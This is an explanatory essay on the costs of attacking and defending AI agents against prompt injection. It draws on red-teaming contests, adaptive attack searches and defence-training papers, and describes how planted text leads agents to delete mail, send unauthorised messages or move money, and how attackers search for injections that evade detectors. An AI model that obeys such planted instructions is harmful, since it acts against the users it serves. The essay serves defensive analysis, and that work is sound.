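# The economics of attacking and defending deployed AI agents

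## What do attackers and defenders of AI agents pay for?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a code shell, to carry out a user's task. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works as a loop of steps. The agent starts with standing instructions from its developer and a request from its user. It may fetch background documents from a database, and it may reason about a plan. The model then writes a tool call, a short command that names a tool and gives the details of the job, and software outside the model runs it. The result, such as a web page, an email or a file, is added to the text the model has already read, and the loop starts over with that longer text.

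Third parties can attack at that last step through prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads to make it follow their instructions. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives the example of an email assistant that reads an online PDF with hidden instructions and deletes its user's messages. Blunt commands are no longer typical, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of plausible story that con artists use on people.

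The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and people often confuse it with jailbreaking, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model past its own safeguards. Some of the literature blurs the distinction. Wang and colleagues, for example, call malicious input from the user "direct" prompt injection and instructions in outside material "indirect". The distinction matters economically because a jailbreaker works from their own account and wants the output for themselves, while someone who plants an injection has to get it in front of other people's agents and then turn what those agents do into something valuable.

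### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains prompt injection by contrasting it with an older problem, SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by passing the command and the visitor's input to the database separately. The database then treats the input as data to store or look up, whatever it contains.

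A language model has no such separation. It receives one long sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the next token from all of them together. Developers can label the untrusted parts, but the labels are just more tokens. Training can make the model more likely to obey its user than a web page, but doesn't guarantee it. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden an instruction to approve the application, nothing in the model's design marks that instruction as mere data.

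David C therefore describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C doubts that anyone will fully fix this one, and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead. If some injections will always succeed, it matters a great deal whether attackers profit from them.

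### The attacker's break-even condition

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, value an attack on software as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the weakness and building the attack. For injections it helps to add two terms, because many exposures fail and each one may cost something to deliver. An attack then pays when

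*N* × *p* × *v* > *F* + *N* × *c*

- *F* is the discovery cost, what the attacker spends to find an injection that works on the target.
- *N* is the number of agents the injection reaches before someone blocks it.
- *p* is the chance of success per exposure.
- *v* is the attacker's gain per success, after the cost of turning access into money.
- *c* is the cost of delivery per exposure.

In an invented example, an attacker spends $1,000 to find an injection and one cent each time it is delivered to an agent. It works 1% of the time, and each success earns $5. If it reaches 10,000 agents, it succeeds 100 times and earns $500 against costs of $1,100, so the attacker loses $600. If it reaches 100,000 agents, it earns $5,000 against costs of $2,000, a profit of $3,000. Each delivery earns five cents on average and costs one, so the attacker needs 25,000 deliveries to recover the $1,000.

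In general, the break-even reach is *F* / (*p* × *v* − *c*). A tenfold rise in the discovery cost *F* moves it from 25,000 agents to 250,000, which the attacker might still be able to reach. A fivefold fall in *p*, to 0.2%, means that no number of agents will repay *F*, because each exposure then earns one cent and costs one cent. Lowering *p* has this effect only if delivery costs something. Where delivery is nearly free, even a tiny *p* is profitable if the reach is large enough, so the defender has to rely more on limiting the reach, raising *F* or leaving less to steal.

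Published test results usually don't give *p*. Researchers mostly report an attack success rate, the share of test tasks in which at least one injection worked within a stated number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, a hundred attempts would produce a success rate of about 63%. Those attempts are part of the search for a working injection, so their cost belongs in *F*, which researchers have only begun to estimate. The injection the search finds may then work nearly every time on one agent and hardly ever on another doing a different task.

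### Which term each defence changes

Kurakin and colleagues sort defences into three kinds: further training of the model, filters that detect injections, and system designs that restrict what the agent can do. Vendors, websites and banks can add other defences outside the agent.

| Defence | Main effect on the condition |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to ignore them | Lowers *p*, raises *F* |
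| Filters on incoming material | Lower *p*, raise *F* |
| Limits on the agent's tools, or a user's approval before risky actions | Lower *v*, and lower *p* for the actions they cover |
| Campaign blocking, which stops an attack in use for all users of a service | Lowers *N* |
| Frequent model changes | Lower *N*, and may force the attacker to pay *F* again |
| Spam filters and the removal of planted text by websites | Raise *c*, lower *N* |
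| Fraud checks and reversible payments | Lower *v* |

Some defences change their term much more than others. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, which add very little to *F* because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. He thinks monitoring is more useful than its small role in most designs suggests, because an attacker probably has to refine an attack on the live system, and repeated failed tool calls could expose the attempt before it succeeds.

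Unlike the rest, limits on tools can work even when the model follows the injected instructions every time. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes material from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then reach only what the stranger could already reach. This pushes *v* towards zero whatever the value of *p*, but it also rules out many of the things people want an email assistant to do.

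### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

An attacker can meet the condition with a mass attack, where *N* is large and *v* can be small, or with a targeted attack on one or a few victims, where *v* must be large enough to cover the whole discovery cost. With the invented figures above and a single exposure, the gain from success would have to exceed $100,000.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes scalable from non-scalable attacks by how their costs grow. Doubling the number of people attacked doubles the cost of a non-scalable attack, because each target takes separate effort, but far less than doubles the cost of a scalable one. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If that campaign only broke even, a targeted attacker who spent an hour of minimum-wage effort on each person would reach 386 people for the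 same money. Personal research does make attacks more effective. In one phishing experiment, tailored emails fooled 72% of recipients and generic ones 16%. But that 4.5-fold improvement doesn't make up for reaching some 900,000 times fewer people, so the targeted attacker has to find people with far more to lose than average.

Finding worthwhile targets is also expensive. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2014) considers a case where one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker must then find a visible feature that is 500 times more common among worthwhile targets than among everyone else. Mammograms have decades of data behind them, yet a positive result is only about 14 times more common among women with cancer than among women without it.

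Mass attackers can reach AI agents unusually cheaply because many agents may read the same source. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) studies an attack closely related to prompt injection, in which a false news item misleads AI trading agents. Writing the item with a language model costs less than a cent, posting it costs almost nothing, and reaching each additional agent on the same feed costs nothing. In a simulation on past market data, one item forced about $16,000 of trades per agent. The estimated profit from trading ahead of them was about $10 per agent, and even that required capital and access to a broker, so the sum a hijacked agent moves is a poor guide to *v*.

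Carlini and colleagues think that language models will erode the distinction between mass and targeted attacks, because software can now tailor attacks to individual victims. They tested part of this claim on the Enron emails, half a million messages to and from employees of the failed energy company. A conventional scanner cost $1.50 to run and found a little over 300 passwords. Language models found over 600, with fewer false alarms, and the cheapest services would have charged roughly $60 to $100. A model also found material that could be used for blackmail, including an affair between two employees.

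That works out at 0.01 to 0.02 cents per message. In the spam campaign, a 4.5-fold improvement in yield would have justified spending less than 0.003 cents per message. Machine reading was therefore still too expensive for the lowest-value attacks, but it cost tens of thousands of times less per message than an hour of somebody's work. The comparison is rough, because reading a message is a different job from tailoring an attack to its owner. These prices are from early 2025, and Carlini and colleagues expected them to fall. The mechanism they describe seems right to me: once tailoring is cheap, *p* and *v* can rise together without the loss of reach that protected ordinary people.

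### Why many possible attacks never happen

There is an old argument that defenders of complex software cannot win. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson (2001) imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker with 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender with ten million hours finds thousands, but probably not the one the attacker found. Anderson puts the defender's chance of having found it at 10% after a year, but the stated rates give a chance nearer 1%, which strengthens the argument. Because an attacker can use any one bug, the defender has to find them all. Anderson allows some ways out, such as a single fix that removes a large class of bugs, or a critical part small enough to check completely.

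Prompt injection looks like a bad case of this, because attackers have an unlimited supply of phrasings instead of the million bugs. But the argument predicts far more harm than people actually suffer. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) examined this puzzle when about two billion people used the internet. Most of them ignored most security advice, yet estimates put the share whose accounts were hijacked each year below 5%.

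They answer that a mass attacker faces the average user, not the weakest one. Suppose 1% of users have their dog's name as their bank password, 1% have the dog's name somewhere a program can find it, and 1% have a bank username that a program can find. An attacker who tries this on a million people gets into one account. If a hundred attackers try it, they all get into the same account and have to share it. Each then gets a hundredth of an account, a hundred million times less than if every attempt had succeeded, even before the bank's fraud checks stop anything. Many people with terrible passwords are safe because an attacker can't tell who they are without paying to attack everyone else too.

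Attackers of agents also need to profit on average, and fraud checks affect them in the same way, but variety protects agents less than it protected internet users. Those users were careless in many different ways, and no single trick worked on enough of them. Customers of one agent service share the same model and often the same default settings, so an injection that works on one customer's agent is more likely to work on the next. This uniformity also helps the vendor, who can change the model or block an attack for every customer at once.

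Florêncio and Herley also limit their claim to strangers who want money. Much of the older argument still holds for spies, people with a grudge, and attackers who have already picked a particular victim.

### What the defender pays

Defenders face four kinds of cost. One-off costs include training a model against injections or rebuilding an agent around tighter permissions. Running costs are extra computing on every task, staff who watch for attacks, and the time users spend approving actions. The third cost is the usefulness lost when the agent refuses or botches a legitimate task, and the fourth is the expected loss from attacks that still succeed.

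A defence can make an agent less useful without a test showing it. Wang and colleagues point out that agents often have to act on what they read, for example when a user asks them to set up a program according to its configuration file. A defence that makes the agent ignore all outside text will score well against injections, but the agent will fail at that job. None of the eight defences they tested combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed. Some that controlled the agent's actions used up to three times the normal computing, and others refused so early that the agent became useless for complex tasks.

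The defender's calculation includes the victim's loss, which is separate from the attacker's gain. If each success in the invented attack described earlier costs its victim $50, then at 100,000 exposures the attacker makes $3,000 and the victims lose $50,000. At 10,000 exposures the attacker loses $600, but the victims still lose $5,000. Making an attack unprofitable is very valuable because a sensible criminal will not repeat it, but the first attempt can still harm victims.

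There is also a limit to what the defender should spend to stop it. If a new approval step took ten cents' worth of time from each of a million users, it would cost $100,000, twice the harm from the larger attack. Florêncio and Herley similarly treat the user's problem as minimising a total, which is what the user spends on every defence plus the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that one succeeds and the service provider fails to step in. It can therefore be rational to leave a known weakness unfixed.

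Usually no single defender weighs every cost, although the analysis above assumes one does. Anderson's main argument is that security fails when the party able to protect a system is not the party that suffers from its failure. The leading example is cash machine fraud. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks grew careless until fraud became epidemic. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security.

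Responsibility for agents is split in a similar way. The vendor can train the model and watch for attack campaigns, the business that deploys the agent chooses its permissions, and the user may lose money or their mailbox. Anderson also explained that vendors in a young market tend to ship first and fix later because an early lead is very valuable and strict security hinders the outside developers a platform needs to attract.

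Websites that host planted text may lose nothing when somebody else's agent reads it. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian on an earlier form of this problem, when attackers took over home computers and used them to flood large websites with traffic. People might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own machines, but would hardly spend $1 to stop those machines from attacking Amazon. Varian proposed that the networks the traffic came from bear the cost, since they could press their customers to install defences.

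## How much does it cost to find an injection that works?

The discovery cost *F* is mostly the cost of trial and error. An attacker writes an injection, tries it on the target or something similar, and revises it until it works or the money runs out. The total depends on the number of attempts and the cost of each. Researchers published success rates long before they published prices, and many of the early rates were too low because the tests used fixed attacks.

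### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack is text written in advance, often against an older model, and reused to test new defences. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text based on how the target responds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on twelve published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve.

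Two of these defences show how large the gap can be. Spotlighting uses special markers to tell the model which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated jobs for agents, such as handling email, workplace chat and travel bookings. AgentDojo's own fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Participants in an online contest, who numbered over 500, also produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

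Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They did not address how cheaply it could be done. They argue that a defence isn't secure if an attacker can beat it by renting a cluster of chips for a day. That is a sensible standard for a defence meant to stop everyone, but it is less useful for predicting what criminals will do, since they have to recover the cost of renting the chips.

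Cost was an obstacle for earlier automated attacks. According to Nasr and colleagues, one of the best known sends the target 256,000 queries to optimise a string of 20 tokens, and human experts routinely did better by creative trial and error. Newer methods have a language model propose and revise the text, which takes hundreds of attempts instead of hundreds of thousands. Google DeepMind's agent-swarm study takes a similar approach to automating the search.

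Adaptive attacks don't always beat fixed ones. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a defence that restricts which tool calls an agent may make. Fixed attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time on average, and an adaptive attack only 2.6%. The paper warns that this was one handwritten attack on one weak model, so the low figure may reflect a poor attack as much as a good defence. Still, one would expect a low figure, because limits on tool calls don't depend on the model resisting the injection. On the workplace chat tasks, Progent reduced the share of legitimate jobs the agent completed from 47.5% to 20.8%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls.

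### How success grows with the number of attempts

Let *q* be the chance that a single attempt works during the search. If attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *q* = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. The first success takes 1/*q* attempts on average, which is 100 here. On these assumptions, a defence that cuts *q* tenfold makes the average search ten times as long, but an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed.

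In practice, the chance that at least one injection works rises more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if the attempts were independent. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 79% after eight attempts and nearly 100% after thirty. The measured rate was 78.6% after 200 attempts, and 57.1% with safeguards on. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts worked.

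The most likely reason is that some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Suppose a test has 100 tasks. An attempt works half the time on 20 of them and once in a thousand tries on the other 80. The average success rate for a single attempt is then about 10%, so the formula predicts that the attacker will break about 65 tasks with ten attempts per task and practically all of them with 200. The attacker would actually break about 21 tasks with ten attempts, including almost all the easy ones, and only about 35 with 200, because the remaining tasks are so hard to break.

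A single average is misleading for the break-even condition because the number of attempts an attacker needs depends on which tasks they will accept. Someone who will settle for any of the 100 tasks can spread attempts across them and expect a success after about ten. Someone who needs one particular hard task, perhaps because only one company's agent is worth hijacking, should expect to make about 1,000 attempts.

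Attempts aren't really independent. An attacker can improve by learning from failures, but will keep failing if they only reword the same bad idea.

Developers now publish some of these curves in system cards, the documents that report a new model's test results. The rates have fallen quickly during 2026. On an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a security vendor, The Decoder reported the following success rates within 15 attempts:

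| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 2.0% |

In September Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on this benchmark, and has since released version 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Coding agents have also improved. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the Fable 5 card, reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8.

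Anthropic also reported that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. This doesn't establish that the success rate is zero. If attacks worked in 2% of scenarios, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no successes in a test of this size.

In August 2026, OpenAI published results of injection tests on the three versions of GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that between 2.94% and 3.77% of individual attempts succeeded. Anthropic's figures look similar, but they count success within fifteen attempts. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 3.77% per attempt would grow to 44% over fifteen, so success rates are hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The two companies also used different attackers and tasks, so these results don't show that GPT-5.6 is some twenty times easier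 to hijack than Opus 5.

### What human attackers managed in public contests

Contests show how much work a person must do to find an injection that works. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest contest with full public data, which Microsoft and several universities ran from December 2024 to April 2025. Participants sent emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send an unauthorised message. An attack succeeded only if the email turned up in the assistant's search, got past the defences, and caused a tool call with the correct address and content. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts, using 208,095 distinct texts.

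In the main phase, about 3,000 of 370,724 submissions succeeded, or roughly one in 120. Detectors stopped another 21,400 that would otherwise have succeeded, nearly nine in ten of all working attacks. Submissions that the detectors missed were less likely to trigger the tool call, which suggests that attackers have to make an injection less effective to avoid detection.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also found that teams made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against a text classifier, 159 against a detector that examines the model's internal activity, and 506 against a second language model asked to flag injections. If a team made one submission a minute, these would take about an hour and a half, under three hours, and more than eight hours, respectively.

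Those averages include only the teams that succeeded, and results varied enormously even among them. In the scenario where the attack had to extract a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant's model, 60% of the teams that tried beat the text classifier, 32% beat the language-model judge, and 17% beat all the defences together. The organisers then strengthened all the defences and ran a second phase, in which no team beat the full set on GPT-4o-mini. Because they changed so much at once, the result can't show which change mattered.

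Real attackers would have a harder time in some respects. Contest participants knew which defences they faced, got feedback on each stage of an attack, and faced no penalty for failure. Sending five hundred failed emails to a live service might well get an attacker noticed, as David C suggested.

A finished contest also makes it easier for the next attacker to find a working injection. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the old attacks, unchanged, on models that contestants had never targeted. The attacks worked 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5. They also worked 32% of the time on Meta-SecAlign, an open model trained to ignore injections, although earlier benchmarks had put its rate below 5%. The researchers then had a language model write 500 new attacks from a summary of the successful techniques. Without revision, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2.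 These later tests counted only whether the agent made the unauthorised call, so the attacks did not have to evade a detector. Even so, a success rate of one in 50 without revision means that *F* is very low on GPT-5.2.

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena covered more kinds of agent and stronger models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of its first round, a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, which included office tools, code repositories and graphical interfaces. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply to the user showed no sign of it.

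Participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 for judging, and succeeded 8,648 times, or about once every 31 attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% (one in 200) for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% (one in 12) for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prize money comes to less than $5 per success, but most of the real cost was the participants' time.

For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts. The curves in the system cards flatten, but they count each task only once, however many ways there are to break it. The arena counted every new text that worked, and contestants, who could keep producing variations on tasks they had already broken, showed no sign of running out. So a defender who blocks one text at a time shouldn't expect the next one to take many more attempts to find.

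Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on what an attacker could do in one turn with an agent. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing an injection and knew the exact action they had to cause, advantages that an attacker planting text on a website usually lacks. The averages also mix beginners with experts. A few skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes, so finding an injection that worked probably cost an expert much less than the average.

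Dziemian and colleagues also found attack templates that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and several families of models. An attacker pays *F* once to find such a template and can then use it on many targets. But 95 attacks that worked on the open model Qwen failed on every closed model in the contest.

Gray Swan has run further rounds of the arena, up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a three-week public bounty, which several developers funded, for injections that work on production agents. The bounty should give a better idea of what it costs to attack real products, where attackers face every layer of defence at once.

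### What an automated search costs in dollars

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed prices in *SecPO*, which presents a new training method and measures the cost of attacking the resulting model. They ran the automated search from *The Attacker Moves Second* on 80 AgentDojo tasks, with up to 800 attempts per task. Each attempt was a complete run of the agent, which could involve several tool calls.

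*SecPO* mainly tests attacks on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that fits on one high-end graphics card when compressed. The paper tests the model undefended, with the earlier Meta-SecAlign training, and with SecPO. It also tests attacks on two commercial models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last column below is this report's own estimate, calculated from the published averages, and adds the money spent on tasks the attacker never broke.

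| Target | Tasks broken | Attempts per success, mean (median) | Cost per success, mean (median) | Estimated cost per broken task, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 81.3% | 26 (13) | $0.88 ($0.43) | $7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign | 78.8% | 109 (53) | $5.92 ($2.56) | $18 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecPO | 8.8% | 227 (96) | $34.90 ($13.20) | $1,300 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.3% | 164 (29) | $8.64 ($1.44) | $340 |
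| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 70 (29) | $2.68 ($0.91) | $6 |

Fixed attacks again understated how vulnerable the models were. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and never against GPT-5.5, while the adaptive search broke 78.8% of the tasks with Meta-SecAlign and 11.3% with GPT-5.5. Newer and more expensive models are not necessarily safer, since the search broke Gemini 3.1 Pro more often than a small model with no special defence. OpenAI's models did improve substantially. In published results, the same kind of search had an 86% success rate against GPT-5.2, though GPT-5.5 had reasoning switched on and GPT-5.2 did not.

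#### What the dollars include

Chen and colleagues don't itemise the cost of the search, which includes running the model that writes the injections, the model that scores the results and the agent under attack. Dividing mean cost by mean attempts gives about 3 cents per attempt on undefended Qwen, 5 cents with Meta-SecAlign and 15 cents with SecPO. Running the agent probably doesn't explain the difference, because all three versions are the same size and should cost about the same to run. Most of the money may well go to the attacking model. The figures presumably exclude the skilled labour of building the search, which an attacker would also have to pay for or copy.

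Testing injections would cost more if the target agent were more expensive to run. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written. At those prices, an agent run that read 20,000 tokens and wrote 1,000 would cost 20 cents, and 800 runs would cost $160, not counting any other model the attacker paid for.

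#### Counting the failures

The published mean costs cover only successful attacks, but an attacker doesn't know beforehand which searches will work and has to pay for all of them.

In the SecPO row, the search broke 7 of the 80 tasks and failed on 73. Each attempt cost about 15.4 cents, so if every failed search used all 800 attempts at that price, each one cost $123. The 73 failures then cost about $8,980 and the seven successes $244. Dividing the total by seven gives roughly $1,300 per broken task.

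More generally, if *s* is the mean cost of a successful search, *f* the cost of a failed one and *a* the share of tasks broken, the cost per broken task is

*s* + *f* × (1 − *a*) / *a*

The published mean is a fair guide when *a* is high, because the second term is small, but when *a* is low, failures account for most of the cost. SecPO looks about six times as expensive to attack as Meta-SecAlign by the published means, and about 75 times as expensive once failures are included. *TRACE* (2026) makes the same correction for jailbreaks, dividing the average amount spent on each goal by the success rate.

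The $1,300 figure is rough, partly because it is based on only seven successes. Chen and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 3.6% to 17.2% for the success rate, which puts the cost between about $630 and $3,300.

A sensible attacker would also stop earlier. The median success against SecPO took 96 attempts, so at least four of the seven came within that number. Someone who abandoned each task after 96 attempts would make at most 7,680 attempts, spend about $1,180 and break at least four tasks, at around $300 each. Stopping early helps even more against GPT-5.5, where at least five of the nine successes came within 29 attempts. An attacker who stopped there would pay about $24 per broken task, compared with $340 for one who continued to the end. As the flattening curve suggests, a few tasks are cheap to break, and a persistent attacker spends most of the budget on tasks that never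 break.

On 73 of the 80 tasks, about $123 of searching found no injection that worked against SecPO. The true cost of finding one on those tasks is therefore higher than $123, by an unknown amount. Those tasks matter most to a targeted attacker.

The attacker's choice of models affects the cost even more than the decision of when to stop. Chen and colleagues generated the attacks with an expensive commercial model to match earlier work, but they also released a version that uses much cheaper models. That version can make 800 attempts at each of the 80 tasks for less than $200, or about a third of a cent per attempt. If it broke the same seven tasks, each success would cost less than $29. It might break fewer, since the published success rates come from the expensive version, but if it broke only one, that success would still cost less than $200. A defence that relies on the $1,300 figure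 therefore partly relies on attackers using more expensive models than they need.

Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could push the price back up by having their best models refuse to help write injections. They found that recent models from several leading companies refuse, but that some capable models from other developers still help. For now, refusals probably limit attackers' choice of models more than they raise attackers' costs.

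#### One success or a reliable attack

The search stopped as soon as an injection worked once. That is enough to count a task as broken, but not to show that an attacker could rely on the injection, since one that works one time in twenty will sometimes succeed on its first trial. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which prices jailbreaks, includes the cost of testing for reliability. It models an attacker who tries each candidate on a few samples and then tests the promising ones further, and it counts the cost of every candidate that fails. It finds that getting a jailbreak to work once is easy but proving it reliable is expensive.

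The same distinction applies to injections, although the jailbreak prices should not be applied to them. At 15 cents a run, 100 repeat trials would add at most $15. The cost is larger when an injection fails those trials and the attacker has to search again. An attacker planning a mass campaign needs such trials to estimate *p*, and the *SecPO* results provide little information about it.

The test also favoured the attacker, who could tailor each injection to the user's exact request and the other material in the task. In practice, text planted on a website has to work on agents whose tasks the attacker can only guess.

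### What the defender paid for the training

Both SecPO and the earlier Meta-SecAlign method train a model on pairs of answers to text containing an injection. One answer follows the user's request, and the other follows the injection. Training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. Both methods also discourage large changes to the model's original behaviour so that it stays useful.

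Chen and colleagues noticed a flaw in Meta-SecAlign. It ties the new model to the original model's responses to the injected text, and the original model often obeyed the injection. SecPO instead ties the new model to the original model's responses to the same text with the injection removed. This clean version is always available during training because the researchers added the injection themselves.

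SecPO also trains on stronger attacks than Meta-SecAlign, which uses fixed injections. An automated attacker makes 240 attempts on each training example to find the best injection against the current state of the model. On a separate test of instruction-following with Qwen3.6-27B, adding stronger attacks to Meta-SecAlign's method reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 93.7% to 60.9%. Changing the method as well reduced it to 13.3%. The resulting model averaged 89.1% on six tests of ordinary usefulness, compared with 88.9% for the undefended model.

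The full procedure ran on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and took 18 hours on 16 H200s, which are high-end AI chips. Chen and colleagues saved the injections it produced and used them to train the larger Qwen model, which took seven hours on eight H200s. The two runs used 344 chip-hours in total, which would cost about $1,000 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour.

The practice attacks may have cost more. The training set has 19,157 examples, so 240 attempts on each makes about 4.6 million. Nearly every attempt needed one call to a commercial model to write the injection and another to score the result, or about nine million calls in all. Chen and colleagues don't state these fees. At an assumed tenth of a cent per call, they would total about $9,000 and bring the cost of the whole project to around $10,000.

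By a similar rough estimate, the attacker spent about $9,200 to break seven tasks on the finished model, which is close to what the training cost. The training protects everyone who uses the model, and its cost doesn't rise with the number of attackers. The attacker got seven injections, each fitted to one task, though some might happen to work elsewhere too.

Both sides can also save money by reusing published work. Chen and colleagues released their injections as a training set, so another developer can skip the expensive search and pay only for something like the seven-hour run. When they replaced the weaker practice attacks in a different training method with their own injections, attack success rates fell by a factor of 2.5 to 22.5. They also released the trained model, so an attacker can download it and search for injections without any vendor seeing the failed attempts.

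## What does it take to turn a working injection into a profitable attack?

In the searches that Chen and colleagues priced, an injection only had to work once in a test, and no money was transferred. A criminal has to leave the text where some agent may read it, usually without knowing the agent's model, task or safeguards. The hijacked agent must also be able to do something that makes the criminal money.

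For a criminal, the chance of success per exposure (*p* in the break-even condition) is therefore a product of three chances:

*p* = *h* × *o* × *g*

- *h* is the share of agents reading the text that hold a permission the attacker can use, such as access to a wallet.
- *o* is the chance that such an agent obeys.
- *g* is the chance that the action goes through and the attacker keeps the proceeds.

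Tests on models estimate *o*, often in conditions that favour the attacker, and in effect set *h* and *g* to 100%. If all three were 10%, one exposure in a thousand would earn the attacker money.

### Getting an agent to read the text and obey it

An attacker can set up a website for a few dollars, but most of the effort goes into attracting visitors by competing with legitimate sites for search ranking. A comment on a popular site reaches that site's readers for free until a moderator deletes it. An email can reach one chosen person, but it has to get past the spam filter, and then an agent has to open it during a task.

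In practice, most people who plant injections put them on sites they run. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for known injection phrases and reviewed the matches by hand. It found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Site operators had written 81% of them. Another 18% were in material that outsiders supply to a platform, such as job postings, and less than 2% were in comments and other posts by users. Either moderators remove such comments quickly or few people have tried this easy method.

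Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing injections. Smaller models obeyed the injections in up to 8% of trials when they received a page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. An attacker usually can't tell which form an agent receives. The injections were mostly crude, and one produced by a careful search would probably do better, but the search would have to allow for all these unknowns.

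Attackers also get much less feedback than researchers do. They see only whether the money or data arrives. If nothing does, they can't tell whether no agent read the page, the agents that read it ignored the injection, the agents had no way to pay, or a user refused to approve the payment. Attackers can learn more by practising on their own copy of the target. This may cost little more than a subscription for a popular commercial agent, but it is much harder for a company's private agent with its own instructions and tools.

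### Finding a useful permission and keeping the proceeds

An agent that only summarises web pages can mislead its user but can't send anyone money. Agents that can pay, send email or run commands are worth more to an attacker, but they are rarer, and their owners have more reason to add spending limits and approval steps. The attacker therefore faces a trade-off between *h* and *v*, the gain per success. More agents can make small payments without approval than large ones, but a small payment earns the attacker less.

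An attacker who steals money must also keep it. Banks can reverse a card payment, and the company that processes it usually has some record of who owns the receiving account. Cryptocurrency transfers are normally final, but anyone can follow them on a public ledger, and exchanges can freeze the coins when a thief tries to cash them in. After hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October, other parties froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion of it, or 45%, within five days (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

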